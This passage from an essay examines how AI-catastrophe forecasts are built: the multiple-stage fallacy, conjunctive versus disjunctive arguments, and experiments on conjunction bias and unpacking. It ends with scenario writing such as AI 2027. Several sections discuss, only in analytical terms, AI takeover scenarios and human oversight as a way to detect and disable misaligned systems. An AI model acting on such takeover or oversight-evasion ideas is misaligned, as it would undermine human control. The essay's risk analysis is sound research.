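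Conditioning on earlier steps can also lower the probability of a later one. In Carlsmith's argument, a trillion dollars of damage would show that safety measures had failed, which makes disempowerment more likely, but it would also alarm governments, which makes disempowerment less likely. A forecaster has to weigh both effects rather than raise the probability of every later step.

Another error is avoiding probabilities near 100%. If each of ten steps has a 99% chance, the product is about 90%. A forecaster who is uncomfortable going above 90% for any step will get 35% at most, and one who assigns 80% to each will get 11%. Someone who wants a low answer can get it by adding steps. The remaining markets in Silver's case implied roughly 90% for one stage and 80% for the other, and Yudkowsky points out that those figures would have sounded very overconfident without a market behind them.

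The last error is leaving out other routes to the outcome, as in the three-question model. For example, somebody might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith acknowledged this error, so he called the product of his probabilities a lower bound and would have added a percentage point or two.

All three errors are real, but it is less clear how often people make them. Silver's forecast is a single case that Yudkowsky picked after it had gone wrong. Traders had also seen months of polls and votes by then, so the markets' 74% reflected more than the fact that Trump had passed four stages.

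Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate, in about thirty steps, for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Some readers of Yudkowsky's post complained that it had not shown which of Kaufman's numbers were wrong. Another reader, who had made forecasts for the Good Judgment Project, recalled top forecasters there multiplying the probabilities of successive steps all the time.

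The AI estimates give mixed evidence. Kokotajlo, who worried about the fallacy in his review, gave a total of 65%, although his steps multiply to 44%. The superforecasters' total was five times their product, but multiplying medians can alone create such a gap. Suppose one person gives two steps probabilities of 90% and 20%, a second gives 20% and 90%, and a third gives 20% and 20%. The median for each step is 20%, so the product of the medians is 4%, but two of the three people believe the total is 18%. Most of the other reviewers gave totals that match their products, although some may have calculated those totals by multiplying their steps.

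Carlsmith tried to check his answer by shortening the argument to three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which also multiply to about 5%. He also wrote a version that estimates the probability of avoiding catastrophe, and got about 95%. Neither check is strong, because he deliberately made the versions consistent and was already used to thinking in six steps.

Assigning a single probability to the whole claim would not solve the problem, because it can obscure how many separate things have to happen, as Carlsmith argued in the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021). For example, someone who gives one number for "AI takes over" may never ask whether people would recover from the first serious failure.

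### Many ways to fail, many ways to survive

Soares thinks that survival, rather than catastrophe, depends on a chain of steps. Posting as So8res (2022), he argued in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* that survival is the narrow target for humanity to hit, in reply to people who kept telling him that catastrophe sounded like one. He considers catastrophe *disjunctive*, meaning that any one of many failures can cause it, and survival *conjunctive*, meaning that many things must all go right. He put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%.

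He lists many requirements. Some organisation needs a workable plan for using AGI to keep the world safe, and enough time to carry it out. Researchers need to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it. The organisation's managers need to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and its staff must not leak the technology.

Soares himself raised the objection that multiplying the chances of meeting all these requirements could be the same fallacy in reverse. He agreed that the requirements are correlated, because a civilisation competent enough to meet one is more likely to meet the others. Suppose there is a 20% chance that humanity is competent. If it is, it has a 95% chance of meeting each of ten requirements, and if not, a 50% chance. The average chance of meeting a single requirement is 59%, and raising that to the tenth power gives a 0.5% chance of survival.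 The correct answer is 12%, nearly all of it from the competent case.

Soares therefore accepts that a longer list can't lower the probability of survival below the chance that he is wrong about human competence. He is pessimistic about competence because of failures such as the US government's early response to COVID-19. The length of his list therefore matters much less than that one judgement, which someone could dispute without disputing any item on the list. titotal also objected that Soares's argument assumes an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. If the AI might lose, a failure on the list would not necessarily lead to ruin.

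Survival can be split into many routes as well. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable systems that want to destroy humanity.

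Any one of these routes would prevent doom, so doom requires all four to fail. Its probability is the chance that the first route fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. If each route has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of doom is about 6%. If each has a 10% chance, it is about 66%. For the probability of doom to be below 1%, each route must have more than about a 68% chance of working. Cappelen and colleagues argue that ruling out a significant risk would require unreasonable confidence in these routes. However, they consider a period of a few thousand years, and a plateau lasting that long is much harder to expect than one lasting until 2070.

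The form of the argument therefore doesn't determine the probability. Anyone can rewrite Carlsmith's six steps towards disaster as six ways to avoid it, since disaster requires every step. Lifland, another of his reviewers, thought that Carlsmith's framing leads people to underestimate the risk, but he still reached 30% with the same six steps.

People are prone to a particular error with each form. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how listing alternative routes can inflate a probability. If ten independent routes to disaster each have a 2% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 18%. If the forecaster finds 2% too dismissive and writes 10% for each, that chance rises to 65%.

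Correlation is a problem here too. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) argues that if we have no idea how reliable the four survival routes are, the relationships between them make doom more likely than it first appears. For instance, if each route alone has a 50% chance of failing, but the failure of the first raises that chance to 70% for each of the other three, the probability of doom is 17%, not 6%. The routes might be linked in this way because a civilisation too disorganised to agree on a ban would also be bad at oversight.

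Leonard Dung, a philosopher who commented on the same work, suggests using both forms together. A list of routes to disaster or to survival will probably be incomplete. Leaving out routes to disaster makes the estimate of doom too low, while leaving out routes to survival makes it too high. He gives the example of a route to survival that hardly counts as human oversight: a world with many powerful AI systems that humans don't control, in which none takes over because the others would stop it.

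In the three-question model, the chain of automated research, no agreement and an incident has a probability of 12%, so the total risk is at least 12%. A forecaster could also list two ways to avoid an incident: automated research never happens and nothing else goes wrong (47.5%), or it happens with an agreement that works (9%). Together these have a probability of 56.5%, so the risk is at most 43.5%. The true risk is lower, at 15.5%, because the list leaves out futures where automated research happens without an agreement but no incident follows. But these bounds hold only because the model's probabilities are correct. If a forecaster overestimates the probabilities of the steps towards disaster, the supposed lower bound can be higher than the true risk. Dung notes that if the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

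### When the probabilities are themselves uncertain

Carlsmith's range of 1% to 40% raises a further question about what to do with several possible values for each step. Suppose a disaster takes two steps. Each is equally likely to have a true probability of 10% or 90%, and learning about one step reveals nothing about the other. There are four equally likely cases:

| Step 1 | Step 2 | Product |
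|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% |

The median product is 9%, but the mean is 25%. Someone betting on whether the disaster will happen should use 25%, because over many such situations a quarter would end in disaster. The median still correctly indicates that the risk is 9% or less in three of the four cases. If one unknown fact determined both probabilities, only the 1% and 81% cases would remain, and the mean would rise to 41%.

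In 2022 a health economist applied this kind of analysis to an adapted version of Carlsmith's steps that assumed AGI would arrive. Forty-two readers of forums that discuss AI risk gave a probability for each step. The economist then generated 5,000 artificial forecasts by drawing a random respondent's probability for each step and multiplying the results. The risk was below 3% in about half of these forecasts and 50% or more in about 5% of them.

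Low forecasts were so common because one low answer makes the whole product low, however high the other answers are. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding a step at 100% leaves that unchanged.

The economist's headline estimate was 1.6%. To get it, the economist converted each forecast to odds (the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't), took the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n numbers), and converted the result back to a probability. The ordinary mean of the same forecasts was 9.65%. Critics objected that the ordinary mean is the right one for a bet, which is true if the artificial forecasts stand for possible worlds. In the two-step example, the economist's method gives about 12.5%, half the correct 25%. A geometric mean can be sensible for the different task of combining several people's opinions about the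 same event.

A deeper objection was that drawing each step separately has the same weakness as Kokotajlo's button. If one person gives all six steps 10% and another gives them all 99%, their totals are one in a million and 94%. If each person is equally likely to be right, the risk is 47%. Drawing each step separately from the two people gives an average of only 2.6%, because most of the artificial forecasts mix the optimist's estimates with the pessimist's.

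The economist checked this by keeping each respondent's answers together. The mean rose from about 9.6% to 17.3%, and the headline figure rose from 1.6% to 2.3%. Extreme answers had an even larger effect on the headline figure, which rose to about 7% when the economist dropped the highest and lowest tenth of answers to each step.

The average estimate among Carlsmith's twelve reviewers depends heavily on which kind of average is used. The median of their totals is about 3%, while the mean is about 17%, mostly because of the high totals from Soares, Kokotajlo and Lifland. Not many of the reviewers had totals close to either number.

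The spread still matters for deciding what to find out. The economist compared it to buying a house in an area where the average yearly risk of fire is 10%. Every house might have that risk, or one bad electrician might have wired about a fifth of them, leaving those with a 50% risk and the rest with 1%. A buyer who knows nothing more faces about the same risk either way, but in the second case it is well worth finding out who did the wiring. In the survey, answers about whether people could contain a misbehaving AI best distinguished the low-risk forecasts from the high-risk ones. Carlsmith and the superforecasters also differed by the largest factor on the disempowerment step, which he put at 40% and they put at 5%.

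## Experiments on how detail and division change judged probability

Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed about steps they had all read in much the same words. An estimate can also change when only the wording changes. Psychologists usually test this by giving similar groups of people different descriptions of the same event, such as a brief one and a detailed one, and comparing their estimates.

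These experiments show weaknesses in both methods. Some show that a concrete scenario can make an event look too likely if it is a good story, and others show that people judging a broad branch forget much of what its general label covers.

### A reason for a diplomatic break

An event together with its cause can't be more probable than the event alone, because every future that contains both also contains the event. Judging otherwise is called the *conjunction fallacy*. In the three-question model, for example, the probability of an incident (C) is 15.5%, and the probability of an incident together with automated AI research (A) is 13%.

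In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two powers would completely suspend relations that year.

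The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, so adding a condition more than tripled it.

Two other questions produced smaller differences in the same direction. The forecasters put the probability of a 30% fall in American oil consumption at 0.22%, and the probability of the same fall together with a dramatic rise in prices at 0.36%. In a separate group of 245 students, those asked about a North American flood that drowned more than 1,000 people put its probability at 2.2%, while those asked about a Californian earthquake that caused such a flood said 3.1%.

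Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely a cause is to produce an effect than how likely both are to happen, and that their answer to the first question raises their answer to the second. In the three-question model, the probability of an incident given automated research is 26%, and the probability of both is 13%. Someone asked for the probability of both might start near 26%, adjust downwards and stop at 18%, which is higher than the model's 15.5% for an incident with or without automated research.

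If this is right, the added detail has to look like a cause or at least a sign of the event. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether it was more probable that a randomly chosen man had had a heart attack, or that he had had one and was over 55, and 58% chose the combination. When they asked 90 people the same question with the heart attack and the age belonging to two unrelated men, the share fell to 29%.

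Adding a motive can similarly make an event seem more likely. Students read about a secretive businessman under police investigation and ranked several possible police conclusions by likelihood. When one conclusion was that he had killed an employee, 23% of the students ranked it above his being a drug addict. When that conclusion also said he killed the employee "to prevent him from talking to the police", 50% ranked it higher.

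These results are a reason not to judge the probability of an AI future by how convincing its story is. Adding a plausible cause at a weak point in the plot makes the story more coherent but less probable. Tversky and Kahneman still thought scenarios useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible. They also warned that stories make a plan look too promising when it would succeed through a series of likely steps. The plan might be just as likely to fail, but in many different ways, each improbable, and no single story covers them all.

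Detail seems to have the opposite effect in the multiple-stage fallacy, where splitting an event into steps makes it look too unlikely. The effects differ because people in these experiments judged the whole story at once, whereas Silver and Carlsmith assigned a probability to each step and multiplied them.

### Whether people misread the question

The most famous example of the conjunction fallacy is about a fictional woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Tversky and Kahneman had people rank eight statements about her by probability. The great majority ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller".

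Doctoral students in decision science who had taken several advanced courses in statistics also ranked the combination higher on average. But when Tversky and Kahneman left out the description and called Linda only a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone ranked the statements correctly.

Critics reply that many people understand the question differently from the experimenters. Someone who sees both statements may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is *not* a feminist, since the list would otherwise seem redundant. "Probable" can also mean something like "believable" in everyday speech. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that such misreadings happen. In an earlier study, most people had judged a description more likely to fit a physical education teacher than a teacher, perhaps because they took "teacher" to exclude physical education.

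The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that many such errors disappear when people are asked about frequencies, such as how many people out of 100 fit each description. In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, Collins reviews this long dispute and sympathizes with Gigerenzer's approach, but much less with his attempts to refute the original findings. Tversky and Kahneman had themselves noticed that the error is much rarer when people are asked for counts. It remained common when they asked for percentages. Of 147 students asked what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had one and were over 55, 65% gave a higher figure for the second group.

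Misreading "probable" or "and" can't explain every case, because people made the same error on a question that contained neither word. Tversky and Kahneman described a die with four green faces and two red ones, and had 59 people choose a sequence of rolls to bet on from options that included RGRRR and RGRRRG. The longer sequence starts with the shorter one, so it can't come up more often, but 63% preferred it. It looks more like the die because it has more green.

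The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* makes a similar defence of the diplomatic experiment. Each forecaster saw only one statement, so nobody could have read it as "suspension but no invasion". This answers that objection well, but the design raises another. Poland was under martial law in July 1982, and a forecaster asked about an invasion might reasonably have taken the question as a hint that informed people were worried about one. The experiment shows that the description changed the estimates, but not that any particular forecaster held contradictory beliefs.

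Readers of AI scenarios are in much the same position as those forecasters. They see one detailed story, and nobody asks them to judge the outcome on its own. It may be sensible for them to raise their estimate if the story describes a route to the outcome that they had overlooked, but the writer's choice of that route is not itself evidence for the outcome.

### Imagining an election

Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, found that imagining an event can make it seem more likely, even when people read no story about it. Before the 1976 American presidential election, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did.

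In another experiment, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game. The two groups did not differ in their predictions of the team's overall record, so the effect is less reliable for some questions than for others.

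Some students in both experiments also had to explain the outcome they imagined, but this made no further difference. Carroll concluded that imagining an event makes it easier to bring to mind, and that people take this ease as a sign that the event is likely. Psychologists call this the *availability heuristic*. It often works, because common events are usually easier to remember than rare ones.

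Carroll compared people who had imagined Carter winning the election with people who had imagined Ford winning. We can't tell from this whether imagining a Carter victory raised his judged chances, imagining a Ford victory lowered them, or both. The experiment also leaves open whether people could correct for these effects by imagining every outcome, so that the effects cancel out.

### When the futures of Canada added up to 158%

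The psychologist Philip Tetlock tried something close to this remedy with political experts and reported the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He had them work through detailed scenarios for the break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy. Consultants sell such exercises as a cure for overconfidence.

Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100%, as they should when exactly one of the possibilities must happen. Afterwards, the experts judged every possibility more likely, and their probabilities for Canada added up to 158% on average, according to the economist Bryan Caplan's summary for Econlib (2006). Tetlock describes how an abstract possibility turned into a series of vivid ones, in which Quebec secedes, Alberta considers closer ties with the United States and the Maritime provinces try to stay with Ontario. It became "increasingly taxing"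 to keep the other possibilities in mind.

LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment* reports that scenarios raised the judged probability of change more than that of the status quo. Scaling every answer down by the same factor so that the total is 100% would therefore not restore the original probabilities. Suppose an expert began with 70% for the status quo and 30% for change, and the scenarios raised these to 80% and 78%, a total of 158%. Dividing both by 1.58 gives roughly 51% and 49%, so change still looks much more likely than it did before.

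Tetlock divided experts into *hedgehogs*, who explain most things by one big theory, and *foxes*, who combine many ideas and criticise their own. Foxes generally forecast better, but in the scenario exercises they inflated their probabilities more than hedgehogs did, and foxes working on their own specialty inflated theirs most.

This makes sense if a scenario's effect depends on the reader's cooperation. An expert on Canada can supply realistic details that an outsider can't, and a fox is willing to take them seriously. A hedgehog dismisses whatever their theory rules out. *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (Tetlock and Lebow, 2001) found that experts with strong theoretical commitments were more likely to reject suggestions that history had nearly gone another way.

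When Tetlock confronted the experts with their impossible totals, hedgehogs tended to return to their original forecasts, while foxes moved towards the relative probabilities they had formed during the exercise. The exercise had mostly raised the probabilities of events that did not happen, so the foxes' revision was probably not an improvement. LeCompte calls the evidence of lost accuracy limited, so the impossible totals are the better-supported finding.

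The exercise counts heavily against writing a set of scenarios and then asking how likely each one feels. It counts less against random sampling, in which the forecaster sets the probabilities before seeing the futures and counts draws to get the answer. However, in Kokotajlo's five-year procedure the forecaster revises the probabilities after each draw, and may set them too high after writing a vivid story about the previous five years.

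### A car that won't start

People also underestimate the probability of whatever a list of broad branches leaves out. A *fault tree* is a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) used one showing why a car might fail to start. It had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems".

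*Facts vs. Fears*, a later paper by the same researchers (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), describes the experiment in detail. People estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Some saw the full tree and others saw one with three branches missing. Those who saw the shorter tree should have counted the missing causes under "all other problems". For example, people who saw the full tree gave 19.5% to the starting system, 14.4% to ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to "all other problems". If the first three branches are missing, "all other problems" should therefore get the total, 46.8%.

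| People who saw a shorter tree | Missing branches | Given to "all other problems" | Consistent with the full tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | battery, fuel, other engine problems | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience, yet they gave the missing causes less than half the share they should have. The groups were small, so the percentages are rough, but the gaps are much too large to come from rounding or a few careless answers.

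A further study by Slovic and colleagues found that people who saw a shorter tree also judged starting failures less likely overall. In AI forecasts, a short list of routes to disaster may likewise lower the estimated probability of disaster itself, even when the list includes "some other way". The finding also supports Dung's concern about incomplete lists.

Fischhoff and colleagues found that people judged the same causes to be more important when a fault tree presented them as two branches instead of one.

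*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations for why people underestimate the probability of causes omitted from a fault tree. People may fail to think of the omitted causes. They may be unsure which category a cause belongs to, and so count an omitted cause under a branch they can see. Or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. Russo and Kolzow varied the credibility of the tree's source, and separately watched people list causes and sort them into categories. They found that failing to think of causes was a broad threat to these estimates, and that unclear categories sometimes made the problem worse.

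### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler put many of these results into one formula in their *support theory* of 1994. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of *support*, which is how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

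Here s(A) and s(B) are the support for the two descriptions. *Unpacking* means replacing a broad description with a list of specific cases. According to the theory, this usually increases support. The list can remind people of cases they had forgotten and make others more vivid.

In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students estimated the percentage of American deaths due to different causes. One group gave natural causes 58%. Other students, asked about the parts, gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, which adds up to 73%. For unnatural causes, such as accidents and homicide, the estimates were 32% for the whole and 53% for the sum of the parts.

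Unpacking raised the students' estimate for natural causes from 58% to 73%, which was more accurate, since more than 90% of American deaths have natural causes. It also raised their estimate for unnatural causes from 32% to 53%, which was less accurate. The experiment shows that broad and detailed estimates disagree, but a forecaster needs other evidence to know which to trust.

In an invented example of the formula applied to AI, "a serious incident" has a support of 2 and "no serious incident" has a support of 8, so the judged probability of an incident is 2/10, or 20%. Listing several ways an incident could happen might raise its support to 4, which gives 4/12, or 33%. If the forecaster also lists ways the period could pass safely, and this doubles the support for "no serious incident" to 16, the estimate returns to 4/20, or 20%. Unpacking only one side shifts the estimate toward that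 side, so writers who describe ten disasters and no recoveries will probably make disaster seem more likely to readers, whether or not it is.

The formula also explains totals above 100%. For example, three possible outcomes, exactly one of which will happen, might each have a support of 4 when named. A person judging one of them lumps the other two together as "anything else", and this vague description has a support of only 5 instead of 8. Each outcome then gets 4/(4+5), or 44%, and the total is 133%. Tetlock's experts may have done something similar when they focused on one Canadian future at a time.

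But unpacking does not always raise an estimate. In 2004 Steven Sloman and colleagues tested descriptions that named a few examples and then added "or any other". Naming typical examples had no effect, and naming atypical ones lowered the estimate. Neither result was the predicted increase, and support theory as Tversky and Koehler stated it can't explain the decrease, because the longer description still covers everything the original did.

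### The pull towards equal shares

Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found another way in which the division of possibilities affects the answer. In work published in 2005, they proposed that people given a list start by assuming that every item on it is equally likely. They then adjust these equal shares to fit what they know, but not by enough. A simplified version of the idea is:

judged probability = w × (1 / number of items) + (1 − w) × the person's own belief

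Here w is the strength of the pull towards equal shares. Suppose w is 0.4 and a forecaster believes that an international agreement has a 10% chance. If the only options were "agreement" and "no agreement", they would give "agreement" 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10%, or 26%. If "agreement" were one of five options, they would give it 14%. Splitting "no agreement" into four kinds of future would therefore cut the forecaster's estimate almost in half without any new evidence.

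In five studies, Fox and Clemen found that people's estimates were biased toward giving every branch the same probability, both for separate events and for quantities divided into ranges. The bias was weaker when people knew more about the subject, but it affected even leading experts in decision analysis, whose work includes designing questions of this kind. These studies are direct evidence against abstract aggregation, because the forecaster has to choose the branches before estimating them.

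Fox and Clemen argue that forgotten causes and unclear categories cannot fully account for this pull towards equal shares. The pull helps explain why a branch of a fault tree seems more important when it is divided in two, since the two parts start with two equal shares. But it can't explain all of the fault-tree result. The shorter trees had four categories, so equal shares would have given "all other problems" 25%. If the students' real belief was about 47%, the pull could have lowered their answers no further than 25%, but they fell to 14%. The students seem to have also forgotten many of the missing causes.

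### Drawing a few examples in the mind

In 2017, Ishita Dasgupta, Eric Schulz and Samuel Gershman proposed an explanation for much of this, including the awkward finding about untypical examples. They suggest that people judge a probability by randomly sampling possibilities in their heads, stopping after only a few, and noting how many fit the description.

In their model, the mind starts with one possibility, considers another and decides whether to move to it. It always moves if the new possibility is more probable. If the new one is less probable, it moves with a chance equal to the new probability divided by the current one, and otherwise stays put. This is a form of *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, which statisticians use when they can compare two possibilities but can't list them all. After many steps, each possibility comes up in proportion to its probability wherever the chain started,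 but after only a few, the results still depend heavily on the starting point, which the examples in a question can set.

Suppose a category contains a typical example with a probability of 20% and an atypical one with a probability of 2%. Ten other possibilities, at 7.8% each, are outside it. The category's true probability is 22%.

- If the question names the typical example, the chain starts there. Ten of the 11 other possibilities lie outside the category, and the chance of moving to one that has come up is 7.8/20, or 39%. The next thought therefore leaves the category with a probability of 10/11 × 39%, or about 35%, and is inside it 65% of the time.
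- If the question names the untypical example, every other possibility is more probable, so the chain always moves. Only one of the 11 is in the category, so the next thought is inside it about 9% of the time.

Someone who stops after a few thoughts therefore tends to overestimate the category in one case and underestimate it in the other. Dasgupta and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments. People who knew that a scene contained a table judged how likely it was to contain an object whose name begins with C. Their estimates rose when the question mentioned likely objects, such as a chair, and fell when it mentioned unlikely ones, such as a cow, even though both versions ended with "or any other object".

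The same idea fits the earlier experiments. Once people imagine an invasion of Poland, they can easily think of ways it might lead to a diplomatic break. When a branch is missing from a fault tree, nobody starts their search there. As Tetlock's experts went through the Canadian scenarios, each scenario may have prompted them to search for similar futures. The tendency towards equal shares probably needs a separate explanation, since someone can divide 100% by the length of a list without thinking of any examples.

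If people do think this way, abstract aggregation can rely on concrete cases without the forecaster noticing. A forecaster who gives a whole branch a probability of "about a quarter" may feel that the number came from general features when it came from three or four remembered cases. Such an estimate has the sampling error of a tiny sample and the bias of a poor starting point. Shah's practice of reasoning from explicit answers to other questions reduces these errors somewhat, provided the forecaster didn't get those answers in the same way.

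### From next year's news to decades of AI

Language models now make forecasts too, and researchers have started to check whether these are consistent with one another. A model that gives both main parties a 60% chance of winning the same American presidential election has made an error that anyone can see before the vote. In work presented in 2025, Daniel Paleka and colleagues asked model forecasters sets of logically related questions and measured each inconsistency by the profit a trader could make by betting against it. They found that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

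Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths had earlier found that language models' probability judgments break the rules of probability in ways that resemble human errors, and linked this to theories of mental sampling. So a forecaster who uses a model to supply the probabilities for random draws should check that they add up to 100%. This check won't catch every error, because a vivid prompt could make the probabilities less accurate without changing their total.

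Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, apply the psychological findings to AI scenarios written for defence planners. They argue that more detailed and vivid scenarios seem more likely, and that frightening ones can crowd out the rest. They cite a count showing that 90 per cent of the nuclear war scenarios produced by the research organisation RAND in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely.

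This is a reasonable extrapolation, but Montgomery and Nelson did not test it on readers of AI scenarios. Their remedy is to change as little as possible about the present and to avoid assumptions such as reliance on machine-learning methods that don't yet exist, but a writer who followed that rule in 2020 would have had trouble describing 2026.

Almost none of the experiments concerned events that were decades away or unprecedented. The forecasters in Istanbul considered the following year, and Carroll's students considered an approaching election and a football season. Other experiments asked about cars failing to start, which happens every day, and about causes of death among Americans, which public records document. Tetlock's scenarios come closest to the problem of AI, but even they dealt with a familiar country and a familiar economy.

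It is hard to say whether the effects would be larger for AI. Forecasters have few real cases to recall, so invented ones may influence them more, and Fox and Clemen's results suggest that people who know little will rely more on how the list is divided. Expertise would reduce that reliance, but in Tetlock's exercises the stories misled specialists most. The people best able to judge a list of AI futures may therefore also need to be the most careful about reading the stories before they write down their probabilities.

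## The single best-guess story

Some of the most widely read AI futures are *best-guess scenarios*, each describing a single future in detail. Their writers decide what seems most likely to happen next, add it to the story and continue from there. They don't draw events at random or make estimates for whole branches.

### One period at a time

In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that took the first as given, and so on to 2026. This resembles his five-year procedure, except that he chose the events himself instead of drawing them at random. He wanted a story so realistic that he knew of no equally detailed alternative that was clearly more plausible.

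He said in the jasmi.news interview *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* that the story began at a workshop where the research group AI Impacts had people write about the future against a timer. Some wrote dated forecasts like his, and others described a day in a character's life. Finishing his story took him about two months of half-time work.

Kokotajlo meant to continue the story until it reached a decisive outcome, such as extinction or utopia, but he published the story only through 2026. In his unfinished draft for 2027, AI systems take over the world, even though his median date for advanced AI was then about 2029.

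Kokotajlo and colleagues used the same method for AI 2027, with about five people working full-time for more than half a year. They wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started over. When they reached 2027, where AI begins to transform AI research and events become much harder to foresee, they paused to run war games in which each participant played an assigned role. They took only ideas from about 25 such exercises and never copied a whole game into the story. More than 100 people commented on a draft, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

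In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds a series of AI systems that speed up its research, while China tries to catch up and plans to steal them. During 2027 the systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything. The story then splits into a "race" ending, in which humanity dies out, and a "slowdown" ending, in which it survives.

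The team had little evidence to guide some of the politics. They asked people in Washington who would win the 2028 presidential election, but nobody knew, so they chose Vice President Vance as their best guess.

They wrote the race ending without a particular outcome in mind. They added the second ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises, and it took several attempts. That is close to writing towards a chosen ending, which Kokotajlo had designed his method to avoid. So having one good ending and one bad one doesn't mean the two are equally likely.

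### The most likely path is not a typical one

Suppose a story covers 20 independent developments, each with one outcome that is 80% likely. If the writer always picks the likely outcome, the story has a probability of 0.8^20, or about 1.2%. No other combination of outcomes is as probable, but most futures look quite different from this one.

| Unlikely outcomes in the trajectory | Number of such trajectories | Probability of each | Probability of all together |
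|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 20 | 0.29% | 5.8% |
| 2 | 190 | 0.072% | 13.7% |
| 4 | 4,845 | 0.0045% | 21.8% |
| 6 | 38,760 | 0.00028% | 10.9% |

The best-guess story includes no surprises, even though the average future contains four and 93% of futures contain at least two. A future drawn at random would usually include several, and the rest of its story would have to account for their consequences.

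A single best-guess story can leave out something that will probably happen. If governments have a 15% chance of restricting AI each year, the best guess for each year is that they won't, but the chance that they will at some point in five years is 56%. Someone who writes the story one year at a time will therefore leave the restrictions out, even though a single guess about the whole period would include them.

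A reader of the 2021 scenario suspected a related bias. The reader imagined two copies of the same person writing scenarios, one in yearly steps and the other in two-year steps. They might tell nearly the same story, with events taking twice as long in the second version. Step length is only a convenience for the writer, so it shouldn't affect the forecast.

Picking the likeliest outcome at each step doesn't always produce the likeliest trajectory, either. Suppose the probability of automated AI research in the three-question model were 51% instead of 50%. The writer would choose automated research, then no agreement, then no incident. That trajectory would have a probability of 28.6%, while the one in which none of the three happens would have a probability of 41.9%.

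AI 2027 is a best guess on many questions, but its timeline is faster than the team's central estimate. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested thinking of it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that progress is faster than in about four out of five possible futures.

In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they expect the real future to be full of odd, accidental details that would strain belief in a story. They compare this to explaining social media, globalisation and obesity to people in 1925, most of whom had never driven a car or seen a refrigerator. They left such details out of their own story about Sable, which in their words made it "more plausible, and thus less realistic".

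"Plausible" here means easy to believe, which is different from probable, as the experiments on the conjunction fallacy showed. But adding strange details doesn't make a particular story more probable. A writer may correctly guess that there will be four surprises but will almost certainly be wrong about what they are.

### What the details brought to light

Kokotajlo says he learns things by writing scenarios. In 2021, as he worked through the early 2020s year by year, he imagined many people talking to chatbots and realised that they would ask about the chatbots' feelings. He guessed that companies would train the chatbots to give an approved answer, that this would make them dull, and that users would demand more personality.

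In early 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot complained that the company was silencing "Sydney", the personality they had found in it. Kokotajlo had predicted that market pressure would make companies give way, but he reversed that prediction in October 2023. He had overlooked that a handful of companies would control the best models and could resist the pressure. Writing the story had led him to ask a good question about how companies would respond, though his first answer was doubtful.

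Another idea came from an unpublished scenario he wrote while working at OpenAI. If one company pulls ahead and AI starts speeding up that company's research, companies a few months behind gain a reason to call for safety regulation, because the rules would mainly slow down the leader.

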